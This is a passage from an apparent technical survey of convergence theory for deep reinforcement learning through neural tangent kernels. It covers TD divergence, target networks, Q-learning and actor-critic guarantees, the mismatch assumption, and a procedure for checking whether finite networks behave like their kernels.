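Suppose the training data contain only moves from state A to state B, with one action in each state. The TD error is δ = *Q*(A) − *r* − γ*Q*(B). Under gradient flow *Q*(A) changes at the rate −*K*(A,A)δ and *Q*(B) at the rate −*K*(B,A)δ, so

$$\delta' = \bigl(\gamma K(B,A) - K(A,A)\bigr)\,\delta.$$

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the network is a very wide two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer is trained. If the input vector for A has length 1 and the one for B is twice that vector, then *K*(A,A) = 1/2 and *K*(B,A) = 1. The error then grows exponentially at rate 0.4, doubling every 1.7 units of time. If both inputs instead have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, *K*(B,A) is 1/6 and the error decays at rate 0.35. These are the kernel values of an infinitely wide network, so making the network wider cannot prevent the divergence in the first case.

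Most theorems limit inputs to length 1, which keeps *K*(B,A) at or below 1/2 and so rules out divergence with a single transition, but not with two. Suppose the two inputs 60 degrees apart are states that both lead to B, B's input lies halfway between them, and no transitions in the data start at B. The kernel value between B and each of them is 0.361. An error that is the same on both moves then changes at the rate 2 × 0.361γ − 2/3. This rate is −0.017 for γ = 0.9, so the error shrinks, but +0.048 for γ = 0.99, so the estimates diverge.

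Achiam and colleagues derived the general form of this calculation. To first order, a Q-learning step changes the list of all values by α*KD* times the Bellman errors, where α is the step size and *D* holds the frequencies ρ of the state-action pairs in the data. They proved that these steps converge to the optimal values with a fixed *K* if α is small and every pair *i* satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_j\,|K_{ij}|}{\rho_i\,K_{ii}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

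For two equally frequent inputs and γ = 0.9, the off-diagonal kernel value must be at most 1/19 of the diagonal one, which requires an angle of about 84 degrees between the inputs. At 60 degrees, the ratio is 1/3. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and TD learning often converges when it does not hold.

They also computed the kernels of freshly initialised networks on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. ReLU networks commonly had the largest ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal values. This ratio rose with depth and had no clear relation to width.

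Their algorithm, PreQN, solves a linear system with the kernel matrix of each batch, so that a step moves every value in the batch straight towards its target. Without the usual stabilising tricks, PreQN performed about as well as two established algorithms on five simulated robots, although it still diverged occasionally with ReLU units. It cannot fix the example with A and B, because it cancels interference only between samples in the same batch, and B is never in a batch.

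*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) also traces divergence to the kernel. The ReLU kernel between an input and a scaled copy of it grows without limit as the scale increases. The paper's remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network.

### Freezing the target

DQN, which learned to play Atari games from screen images, computes its targets with an older copy of the weights that it refreshes only occasionally. Between refreshes of this target network, training is ordinary least-squares regression, as *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) points out.

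If training in the example with A and B runs to convergence before each refresh, *Q*(A) moves by −δ to match its target, and *Q*(B) moves by −δ*K*(B,A)/*K*(A,A). The refresh then shifts the target by γ times the change in *Q*(B), so it multiplies the TD error by

$$\frac{\gamma K(B,A)}{K(A,A)}.$$

This factor is 1.8 when B's input is twice A's and 0.3 when the inputs are 60 degrees apart. In the example with two states leading to B, each refresh multiplies the error by 1.08γ, which is 0.97 for γ = 0.9 and 1.07 for γ = 0.99. Learning with a target network therefore converges in exactly the cases where plain TD learning does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes a similar point for linear models, where target networks steady the estimates during training but do not change their final values.

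Freezing does help when the data cover every state. Suppose B leads back to itself, half of the samples are moves from A to B and half are moves from B to B, and γ = 0.9. B's input has length 2 and makes an angle of 10 degrees with A's, so a wide network can give the two states any values.

- The earlier model with one weight and values *w* and 2*w* diverges even with a target network, because each refresh multiplies its error by 1.08.
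- The wide network without a target network also diverges. Its estimates oscillate, and the swings grow at the rate 0.034.
- The wide network with a target network converges. Each refresh sets every value to its reward plus 0.9 times the old value of the next state, so the largest error shrinks by at least 10%.

Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*, proved this in general for models that are linear in their weights, which includes the linearised network. An over-parameterised model with a target network converges if the refreshes are far enough apart and a certain matrix has a norm of at most 1. In kernel terms, the matrix is

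$$K(\text{next},\text{sampled})\;K(\text{sampled},\text{sampled})^{-1},$$

which holds the kernel regression weights for predicting the values of the next state-action pairs from those of the sampled ones. With only moves from A to B, it is the single number *K*(B,A)/*K*(A,A), which is 2 or 1/3 in the two cases.

If every next pair is also a sampled pair, the matrix contains only transition probabilities and its rows add up to 1, so the condition holds automatically. Complete episodes have this property once the final state has a loop back to itself with zero reward. The loop is correct if the episode ended, but introduces an error if the recording stopped early. When the data come from another policy, the method must also reweight the next actions. In a small grid world, the usual importance weights made training diverge, while normalised weights did not.

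Che and colleagues also tested Baird's counterexample, a small problem from 1995 on which TD learning diverges. Plain TD multiplied the error by 1.12 per step in the long run. With a target network the factor was 0.9962, so reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 1,200 steps. Minimising the Bellman error directly would take about 240,000 steps, and GTD2, a gradient-based variant of TD, about a million.

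The regression must nearly converge between refreshes. For the example with two states and a step size of 1, Che and colleagues' formula requires 119 steps between refreshes. If each refresh removes 10% of the error, reducing it to 1% of its initial value takes 44 refreshes, or about 5,200 steps. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, object to target networks because this delay means agents need more experience.

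Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, proved that temporal difference learning with nonlinear models converges on off-policy data under regularity conditions, if the target network is refreshed at a well-chosen frequency.

### The best action in the target

Q-learning replaces the next action's value in the target with the highest value of any action in the next state. The convergence proof for TD learning does not apply to Q-learning, because it relies on the next state-action pair having the same distribution as the current one. Q-learning's next action is the one that currently looks best, which the exploration policy that collects the data may rarely take.

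Cai and colleagues close the gap with an assumption. For any two weight settings *W*₁ and *W*₂ within the projection radius, the linearised network must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q_{W_1}(s,a)-Q_{W_2}(s,a))^2\bigr] \;\ge\; (\gamma+\nu)^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\max_a Q_{W_1}(s,a)-\max_a Q_{W_2}(s,a))^2\bigr]$$

for some ν > 0, with averages over the exploration policy's data. An error in the targets is then always smaller than the error in the estimates that produced it, so the proof for TD learning goes through with the same rates in the number of samples and the width.

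The condition is very strong. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the exploration policy takes each half the time. Suppose also that two weight settings give values that differ by 0.1 for the action that is best under both and agree for the other. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is 0.01(γ + ν)², so γ must be below 0.71. More generally, if the network can change an action's value separately, the exploration policy must take that action with probability above γ². For γ = 0.9 this threshold is 81%, and two actions cannot both exceed it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong but say they know of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning.

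Xu and Gu cover deep networks and consecutive samples, but they need a similar condition, which compares the covariance of the gradients under the exploration policy with their covariance under the greedy actions. The exploration policy must also stay fixed. This excludes the usual practice of taking the action that currently looks best and occasionally a random one, because that policy changes with every update.

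Xu and Gu's bound contains a linearisation error that grows with *T* as √(log *T*) and shrinks with the network width *m* as *m*^(−1/6). *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) objects that, because of this error, no number of samples guarantees a given accuracy. This is true at a fixed width, but the error goes to zero if the width grows faster than (log *T*)³.

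Che and colleagues need no condition on the exploration policy because they take the maximum only over actions that the data contain for each state. With complete episodes and a target network, their Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the decision problem that the dataset describes. It cannot find the best action in a state if the dataset never contains that action there.

### Training on changing batches

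Supervised NTK theory assumes fixed training data, but a learning agent keeps changing the data it trains on. *From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) calls this the primary challenge for the theory of deep reinforcement learning.

St-Arnaud and colleagues handle it by splitting training time into intervals. During interval *b*, which starts at time *t_b*, an infinitely wide network follows gradient flow on one batch *X* of state-action pairs. The targets *y* are the rewards plus γ times the best next values under a frozen earlier version of the estimates. The kernel stays constant across batches, so the solution is

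$$Q_t(x) = Q_{t_b}(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(e^{-(t-t_b)K(X,X)}-I\bigr)\bigl(Q_{t_b}(X)-y\bigr).$$

This is called temporal-difference flow. Each batch adds one term to the value function, so the program stores only one vector of coefficients per batch. This takes far less computation than training an extremely wide network.

The order of the batches affects the final estimates even though the kernel is fixed. In the two-point example, suppose the target is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, and the network trains to convergence on one input at a time. If it trains on the first input and then the second, the estimates for the first and second inputs end at 0.89 and 0. In the opposite order, they end at 1 and 0.33.

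The formula describes how the estimates evolve but does not imply that they converge. If two inputs 60 degrees apart both have the value 1, St-Arnaud and colleagues' kernel for one hidden layer predicts 1.09 halfway between them. With γ = 0.99, the flow therefore multiplies the errors in the example with two states leading to B by about 1.08 at every refresh.

They tested the formula on DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the first experiment, the closed-form solution replaced the network. Its training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. To get this stability, they stopped collecting data during training, trained for less time on each successive batch and restarted that schedule after each collection. A low loss means that the estimates match their own targets, which may be wrong.

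The second experiment used the formula for exploration. An optimisation program searched all valid grid states for the state-action pair with the highest or lowest predicted value, then added it to the training data. The table shows average scores over 100 episodes on an 8 × 8 grid after 1,000 learning steps. SQN is a version of DQN that picks actions with a softmax rule.

| Algorithm | Score without the search | Score with the search |
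|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| SQN | 0.74 | 1.02 |

The standard deviations for SQN were 0.24 and 0.22, so the gain is only slightly larger than the spread. Because the standard game rewards only reaching the goal, St-Arnaud and colleagues added rewards for picking up the key, opening the door and moving closer to the next target. The theory requires deterministic moves and a finite set of states. The search also needs a full description of the valid states and a way to look up the reward of any pair it selects, which a real-world robot does not have.

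### Optimism over many steps

In a bandit, a bonus for uncertain actions is enough to make the agent explore. In a longer task, the agent may have to take several unrewarding steps to reach an informative state, so uncertainty about later states has to raise the value of earlier actions.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, add an exploration bonus inside the value estimates. Episodes have *H* steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a wide network, or a kernel regression, to the observed reward plus the estimated best value at the next step. It then adds a bonus computed from the network's gradients, as in NeuralUCB. The next regression uses these raised values as targets, so a bonus at step 10 carries back to step 1. During the episode, the agent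 takes the action with the highest estimate at each step.

With high probability the estimates are never below the optimal values, so regret in an episode is bounded by the bonuses along its path. After *T* episodes the regret is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}\,(d_{\text{eff}}+\log N_\infty)}\;\sqrt{T} \;+\; \text{poly}(T,H)\,m^{-1/12},$$

where *d*_eff is the effective dimension. The covering number *N*_∞ has no counterpart in the bandit bound. The regression targets contain a value function that the algorithm learned from the same data, so the confidence bound has to hold for every value function the algorithm might construct, and *N*_∞ measures how many essentially different ones there are.

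Halving the width term requires a network 2¹² = 4,096 times as wide, compared with 64 times for NeuralUCB. The rest of the bound has the same problem as in bandits, because *d*_eff√*T* can grow faster than *T*, and the covering number can only make the bound larger.

### When Bellman updates leave the function class

Yang and colleagues claim efficiency "without imposing any additional assumptions on the data-generating model" in their abstract, but their theorem does restrict the environment. For every bounded value function, the expected reward plus the expected next value must be a function with a limited RKHS norm. This property is called Bellman closure or Bellman completeness.

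Value iteration can fail even when the function class contains the optimal values, because it also has to fit intermediate targets, which may lie outside the class. In the example with A, B and one weight, zero rewards make both true values 0, which the model represents at *w* = 0. But if the estimates are *w* and 2*w* with γ = 0.9, one Bellman update gives 1.8*w* for both states, and the model cannot represent two equal nonzero values.

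Random transitions help satisfy the assumption because averaging over next states smooths out jumps in the value function. Deterministic transitions in a continuous state space, which many simulated robots have, generally violate it. The updated value of an action then equals its reward plus the value at one particular next state, so any jump in the value function remains, but the RKHS of a ReLU kernel contains only continuous functions.

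If there are finitely many distinct states and λ₀ is positive, the RKHS contains every function on them, but a function has a large RKHS norm when it takes different values at nearly identical states.

### Pessimism on a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records, cannot test its guesses. If it overestimates an action's value, taking the maximum over actions tends to select that action, and no new experience corrects the error. The usual solution is to subtract the uncertainty bonus from the estimated value instead of adding it.

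Suppose a dataset contains ten rewards averaging 0.4 for the first of the two example inputs and a single reward of 1 for the second. Kernel ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 0.35 for the first and 0.39 for the second, so a greedy learner would pick the second. The uncertainties are 0.29 and 0.56. A pessimistic learner subtracts these from the predictions and gets 0.06 and −0.17, so it picks the first, which has more data.

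Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm VIPeR (2023) gets this effect without computing a bonus. It adds random noise to the rewards in several copies of the dataset, trains a wide network on each copy and uses the lowest of their predictions. The predictions differ most where data are scarce, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate most there. Choosing an action takes only a pass through each network, whereas an explicit bonus requires a calculation with a large matrix.

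The bound on VIPeR's shortfall from the best policy is of order κ*H*^(5/2)*d̃*/√*n* for *n* recorded episodes, where κ measures how poorly the data cover the states and actions of the best policy. With *H* = 10, an effective dimension *d̃* of 5 and κ = 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 1 out of a possible 10 after about 2.5 million episodes, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes Bellman closure.

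### What carries over from kernels to networks

Steier compares such guarantees by the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best. With *S* states, *A* actions and a table of values, the number is of order *SAH*³/ε². With *d* linear features it is of order *d*³*H*⁴/ε², which matches the regret of Yang and colleagues when the kernel has only *d* nonzero eigenvalues. For *d* = 20 and *H* = 10, the linear bound is smaller than the tabular one only if the problem has more than *d*³*H* = 80,000 state-action pairs.

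For kernels and very wide networks, the effective dimension replaces *d*. The optimistic and pessimistic methods also extend to these settings, with an extra error term that shrinks as network width grows. Good data coverage is no easier to get. Steier notes that if a fixed dataset misses part of what the target policy would do, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, however simple the problem is otherwise.

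The table compares the main conditions with common practice.

| Condition | Where it appears | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| The exploration policy stays fixed | Cai and colleagues; Xu and Gu | It changes as the estimates change |
| Exploration covers the greedy actions very well | Cai and colleagues; Xu and Gu | It fails for γ near 1 if the network can change one action's value separately |
| Every next state-action pair is in the data, or the kernel weights are small | Che and colleagues | Stored experience often lacks the next action that looks best |
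| Training nearly converges between refreshes | Che and colleagues | The target moves after a fixed number of steps, or a little at every step |
| Bellman updates stay in the class | Yang and colleagues; VIPeR | Nobody can usually check it |

Steier warns that applying linear guarantees to the features of an arbitrary deep network can give misleading confidence, because the true values may not be linear in those features. The survey proposes fitting value functions by ridge regression on data from a random policy, then checking whether the Bellman error on held-out data grows with the length of the task. Growth is a sign that the function class is wrong. If the error does not grow, that is weaker evidence that the class is right, because a random policy may never reach the states that matter to a good policy.

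## Proving that policy gradient and actor-critic methods converge

Q-learning derives its policy from value estimates. Policy gradient methods instead train a network, the actor, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good the actor's actions are. The proofs treat the critic's training as TD learning for a fixed policy and then bound how much the critic's errors harm the actor.

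### Two kinds of gradient

The policies in these proofs have the form

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\tau f(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\tau f(s,a')}},$$

where *f* is a network and a larger τ makes the policy more decisive. If *J* is the expected discounted reward, the policy gradient theorem gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\bigr],$$

averaged over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Training therefore makes an action more likely in proportion to its value. The natural policy gradient multiplies ∇*J* by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, the average of ∇log π times its own transpose. This corrects for the fact that equal steps in the weights can change the policy by very different amounts.

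Suppose the two inputs 60 degrees apart are the two actions in a single state, with values 1 and 0 and τ = 1. If the better action has probability *p*, the ordinary gradient raises *f* for the better action relative to the other at rate (2/3)*p*(1 − *p*). The factor 2/3 = 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/6 comes from the kernel matrix. The natural gradient raises it at rate 1 for every *p*. Raising *p* from 1% to 50% takes the ordinary gradient 162 units of time and the natural gradient 4.6.

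### Why a wide actor performs mirror descent

The natural gradient is the weight vector of a linear regression. The inputs are the actor's gradient features minus their average over actions, and the target is each action's value minus the average value over actions.

In a very wide network the gradient features stay close to their initial values. If the critic has the same architecture and the same initial weights as the actor, both networks have nearly the same features, and the critic's weights ω already solve the regression. The update then adds ηω to τθ, the actor's weights multiplied by τ, which turns the policy into

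$$\pi_{i+1}(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_i(a|s)\, e^{\eta \hat Q_i(s,a)},$$

where *Q̂_i* is the critic's estimate. This is mirror descent, which picks the policy that maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the old one. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

Each update sets θ to a weighted average of the critics' weights so far and increases τ by η. The policy can therefore become almost deterministic while the actor's weights stay close to their initial values.

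### Where the error comes from

A lemma by Kakade and Langford (2002) expresses the gap to the best policy π\* through the values of the current one:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^*}\sum_a \bigl(\pi^*(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\bigr)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The average runs over ν\*, the discounted frequencies of the states that the best policy visits. In any one state, a mirror descent step with estimates no larger than *q* satisfies

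$$\eta\sum_a(\pi^*-\pi_i)\,\hat Q_i \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_i)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{i+1})+\tfrac12\eta^2q^2.$$

The divergences cancel when summed over *T* updates, except for the first, which is at most log|*A*| for |*A*| actions if the policy starts uniform. With the best η, the average gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl[\,q\sqrt{\tfrac{2\log|A|}{T}} \;+\; 2C\,\varepsilon_{\text{critic}} \;+\; \varepsilon_{\text{lin}}\Bigr].$$

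The first term is the optimisation error, which shrinks with more updates. The second is the critic's typical error. Training controls this error on the states that the current policy visits, but the lemma uses the error on the states that the best policy visits. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the latter by the former times a factor *C*, the root mean square of the ratio between the two policies' state-visit frequencies. The last term arises because a finite actor only approximates the mirror descent step.

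With four actions, γ = 0.9, values up to 10 and 10,000 updates, the optimisation error adds 1.7 to the bound. If *C* = 10, a critic with a typical error of only 0.1 adds 20, twice the largest possible gap.

### Neural policy gradient

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, proved the first results of this kind for neural networks. They use the two-layer ReLU network of Cai and colleagues for both actor and critic, train only the first layer and draw independent samples. Before each policy update, the critic restarts from the initial weights it shares with the actor and runs TD learning, projecting its weights to stay within distance *R* of that starting point.

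For the natural gradient, the gap shrinks as 1/√*T* if the width is of order *R*¹⁰*T*⁶. For the critic alone, the width would only have to grow as *T*⁴. The actor requires the higher power because its linearisation error is multiplied by τ, which grows to √*T*.

After *T* updates, the optimisation term in the theorem is at least (log|*A*| + 9*R*²)/((1 − γ)√*T*). Wang and colleagues scale rewards so that a policy's total reward is at most 1 when each single reward is at most 1. With *R* = 1, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 1 only after about 10,800 updates, and a width of *T*⁶ is then more than 10²⁴ units.

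The analysis uses a number of TD steps per update on the order of the network's width. But the terms in the bound need only about *T*² steps per update, because TD learning's typical error falls as the fourth root of the number of samples. Over *T* updates, that makes about *T*³ samples in total, or about 1/ε⁶ to reach a gap of ε.

The result for the ordinary gradient is weaker. Training approaches a stationary point, where no small change of the weights within the ball improves the policy. The network's width must be of order *R*¹⁸*T*⁸. The policy at a stationary point is nearly optimal if the network can represent a certain function built from the ratio between the best policy's state-action frequencies and its own. Its gap from the best policy then shrinks as *T*^(−1/4).

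Both results assume that the true values of every policy lie in a class slightly smaller than a ball in the RKHS. They also bound the gap of the best of the *T* policies produced, but identifying that policy would take further evaluation.

Wang and colleagues point out that practitioners also share architecture and initialisation between actor and critic. But sharing usually means that the two networks have layers in common throughout training, and the critic keeps its weights from one policy update to the next.

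### PPO in theory and in practice

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limit how far each update can move the policy, PPO through a penalty and TRPO through a hard constraint. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) analyses a variant with a KL penalty, whose optimal policy update is exactly a mirror descent step. A wide network then learns the exponent of the updated policy by least squares. After *K* updates, the gap to the globally optimal policy is of order 1/√*K*, plus errors from the actor's regression and the critic.

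Without those errors, the bound for four actions, γ = 0.9 and a projection radius of 1 is at least 33/√*K* on a scale where the largest gap is 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for about the first 1,100 updates.

As published, the theorem requires an actor width of order *K*⁶ and *K*³ training steps per update, where *K* is the number of updates. However, the error-propagation lemma uses the mean squared error where the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives its square root. Correcting this raises the width to *K*¹² and the steps to *K*⁶. For 1,100 updates, the width increases from about 10¹⁸ to about 10³⁶.

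The algorithm also differs from the PPO that people run:

| | Analysed by Liu and colleagues | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each update | KL penalty with the two policies in the reverse order | Clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities |
| Training the actor | Least squares on a target exponent, with actions drawn uniformly | A few passes of gradient ascent on the actions taken |
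| Critic | Estimates the value of each action | Estimates the value of each state |
| Start of each update | Both networks return to their initial weights | Both continue from their current weights |
| Samples | Independent, from the policy's long-run distribution | Consecutive steps |

The theorem therefore supports taking small steps, as measured by KL divergence. It gives no guarantee for clipping, because the proof relies on an exponential update that clipping does not produce.

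### Dependent samples, many agents and constraints

*Closing the Gap* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) removed two of these idealisations. Its proof allows consecutive samples and bounds the gap of the final policy instead of the best one. The proof uses an inequality that bounds the gap by the length of the gradient plus a constant, so a policy with a small gradient must be nearly optimal. Reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε³ samples, down to a floor set by what the two networks can represent. According to *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026), Gaur and colleagues' analysis relies on discarding most transitions so that the rest are nearly independent. This requires knowing the mixing time, which is how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

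Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025) extended global convergence guarantees to several agents that learn together without a central coordinator. Part of their bound falls as 1/*T* in the number of policy updates, so halving that part takes twice as many updates, compared with four times as many at a 1/√*T* rate. The rate does not count the samples that each agent's critic uses between updates, and the networks' errors remain in the bound.

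Naskar and Aggarwal study tasks that run forever and have a constraint, such as controlling a robot that must keep its average energy use below a limit. The goal is to maximize the average reward per step, without discounting. They add the constraint to the reward with a multiplier λ, which rises whenever the policy violates the constraint.

A short critic run gives a biased estimate, and the bias adds up over thousands of policy updates, whereas random noise largely averages out. Naskar and Aggarwal therefore accept more noise to reduce the bias. Every update includes a short critic run. With probability 1/2, the algorithm also computes the difference between a run twice as long and the short one, multiplies it by 2, and adds it to the short run's estimate. With probability 1/4, it instead adds the difference between runs four times and twice as long, multiplied by 4, and so on. On average,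 the resulting estimate equals that of the longest run. With a budget of *T* = 10⁶, the longest run has about 917,000 steps, but an update takes 784 steps on average.

The gap and the constraint violation then both shrink as 1/√*T* for about *T* transitions, so reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² transitions. The previous best rate with a neural critic in this setting was *T*^(−1/4), which requires about 1/ε⁴. Because the critic has smooth activations, a width of order *T* is enough. Two error terms do not shrink with *T*: √ε_bias for the policy class and √ε_app for the critic. If the best linearised critic has a typical error of 0.1, the bound never falls below that order. The violation is an average over all updates, so policies that break the constraint can be offset by others that satisfy it with room to spare.

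The actor in this theorem cannot be over-parameterised. Naskar and Aggarwal assume that every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix stays above some μ > 0, but the matrix's rank cannot exceed the number of state-action pairs. An over-parameterised actor has more weights than that, so some eigenvalues are zero.

### An audit of a theorem for partial observations

*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* proves a regret bound of order *N*^(5/6) over *N* interactions for agents that see only part of the state. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 64 times as many interactions. The algorithm treats the last ℓ action-observation pairs as the state. Only the critic is a neural network, and the policy follows the mirror descent formula exactly.

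The theorem assumes that two histories with the same last ℓ pairs lead to beliefs about the hidden state that differ by at most (1 − ρ)^ℓ, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Then the best policy that uses only those ℓ pairs loses at most 2(1 − ρ)^ℓ/(1 − γ)² for rewards up to 1. With ρ = 1/2 and γ = 0.99, this bound first falls below 1 at ℓ = 15.

The assumption fails if an early clue matters much later. Suppose a sign at the entrance of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end. If the corridor is longer than ℓ steps, two histories can agree on every remembered pair and still imply opposite beliefs.

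The experiment used CheeseMaze, a maze with 11 states, 7 observations and 4 actions, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The critic had two hidden layers of 64 units and took 500 training steps per policy update. The table gives the bound on the critic's squared error for these settings, with ℓ = 2, ρ = 1/2 and a projection radius of 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here *m* is the width, *d* the depth, *K* the number of critic steps and *p* = 26 the number of input features.

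| Source of error | Order at radius 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Linearising the network | *d*⁶*m*^(−1/3) + (*d*³ + *d*^4.5)*m*^(−1/6) | 31 |
| Limited capacity of the network | (*md*)^(−4/*p*) | 0.47 |
| Finite TD training | (*d*² + *d*^3.5 + *d*⁵)/√*K* | 2.1 |
| Consecutive samples | (*d*^1.5 + *d*³)/√*K* | 0.48 |
| Forgetting older observations | (*d*^1.5 + *d*³)(1 − ρ)^ℓ | 2.7 |

If a run ends at the goal, no value exceeds 1, so predicting 0 everywhere gives a squared error of at most 1. The linearisation term alone is 31 times that bound. For the full run of 100,000 interactions, the simplified regret theorem requires about 7 × 10¹⁰ units.

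The proof also requires the width *m* to be at least of order *d*¹², where *d* is the depth, because linearisation is valid only within a radius of about √*m*/*d*⁶, and weights that represent the true values must lie within that radius. Ignoring constants, this means about 531,000 units at depth 3 and 4,096 at depth 2, which is 64 times the width in the experiment. The paper also allows the depth to grow as log *m*, but a depth of exactly ln *m* would satisfy the condition only at widths above roughly 10²⁰ units.

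Such weights probably don't exist so close to the initial weights. The proof takes them from a general approximation theorem that doesn't depend on the random initialization. A layer of *m* × *m* initial weights with variance 2 has Frobenius norm about √2 *m*, so weights chosen independently of it are at least about that far away. At width 64 and depth 2, this distance is about 90, while the permitted radius is 0.125. Widening the network increases the gap, since the distance grows as *m* and the radius only as √*m*. The simplified bounds assume that the distance stays constant, which amounts to a condition on the value function like the bounded RKHS norm in earlier theorems.

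The regret measures the learned policies by their value in the simplified model with ℓ-step memory, not by the rewards they earn in the real problem. The theorem does prove mixing, which others assume. Each run restarts with probability 1 − γ at every step, so the influence of the starting point shrinks by a factor of γ per step.

In the maze, the method was more stable than Q-learning and improved faster than an actor-critic baseline when it had two or four pairs in memory. With one pair, all three methods did poorly. The results come from three random seeds.

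### The mismatch assumption

Most of these theorems require the factor *C* to stay below a constant for every policy the algorithm produces. Without such a condition, a critic could be accurate in the states the current policy visits but badly wrong in the states that matter for finding a better one.

Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, any mistake leads to a dead end, and the agent stays at the goal after reaching it. With γ = 0.99, a uniformly random policy has *C* ≈ 930, computed over states alone. The critic's error must then be about 1,000 times smaller than if the policies visited the same states, to keep its contribution small. With *H* choices, *C* grows roughly as 2^(*H*/2). If the choices never end and every sequence of actions leads to a new state, *C* is infinite for the random policy whenever γ is above 1/2.

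Mirror descent usually starts from the uniform policy, so this is the value at the first update. In a finite problem with a softmax policy, *C* is always finite, which formally satisfies the assumption, but the O-notation in the result hides how large *C* is.

Wang and colleagues defend the condition as standard in reinforcement learning theory. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* gives the same defence and adds that *C* is small only if the current policy covers the regions that the best policy visits. Liu and colleagues argue that their version is simpler because it compares long-run distributions rather than whole sequences of steps. But the constant that multiplies their actor's error compares only action probabilities. It should also include a ratio of state frequencies, because the error is measured on the states the current policy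 visits, while the proof requires it on the states the best policy visits.

Naskar and Aggarwal avoid a bound on the ratio by controlling the error of the update direction in weight space, where a small error is small in every state. Their assumption about the Fisher matrix is restrictive instead. For a state with two actions and one adjustable weight, the matrix's only entry is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls to 0.0099 when the policy picks one action 99% of the time. The assumption therefore keeps the policy away from deterministic behaviour, which an optimal policy often requires. Their error floor, ε_bias, is also measured on the best policy's states.

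A simulator that can start in any state helps much more. If training restarts in each of the 22 states of the 20-choice task with equal probability, *C* falls from 930 to at most about 4. The agent has to explore if restarts are impossible. The optimistic algorithm of Yang and colleagues explores and needs no mismatch assumption.

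## Testing whether a finite network behaves like its kernel

The proofs for fitting, bandits and reinforcement learning require networks wider than anyone uses, mainly to keep the network close to its linearisation. Anyone who trains a network can check how close it stays, whatever its size.

### The procedure

1. Pick a few hundred inputs of the kind the guarantee covers. For a bandit these are feature vectors of the actions on offer, including the ones the learner did not take. For TD learning they are state-action pairs that the policy visits.
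2. Draw the initial weights many times. For each draw, compute the kernel matrix from the network's gradients and record it with its smallest eigenvalue.
3. Train the network exactly as in the application. At several points during training, compute the kernel matrix again on the same inputs and report ‖*K_t* − *K*₀‖/‖*K*₀‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
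4. Train the linearised network from the same initial weights on the same batches. Compare the two networks' predictions one by one on inputs outside the training set.
5. Repeat all this at several widths, depths and learning rates.

For 256 inputs and a million weights, the gradients take up about a gigabyte. The last step is necessary because the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width together determine whether a network trains lazily (*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026).

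A small change in the kernel matrix can greatly reduce its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀. For two unit inputs 1 degree apart, with only the first layer trained, λ₀ is 0.0029. Raising the off-diagonal entry by 0.0019 changes the matrix by 0.3% in Frobenius norm but cuts λ₀ to a third of its value. The Frobenius norm mostly reflects the large eigenvalues, while the proofs depend on λ₀, so the change is also worth comparing with λ₀.

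The distance the weights move is an even weaker guide. A two-layer network with 20 input features and a width of 100 starts with a weight vector of length about 45. Fitting the labels 1 and −1 to the two inputs 60 degrees apart moves it by about 2.45, or 5%. But if all of that movement were in the units closest to switching, it could turn almost half of the network's units on or off at a given input.

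### Why depth divided by width matters

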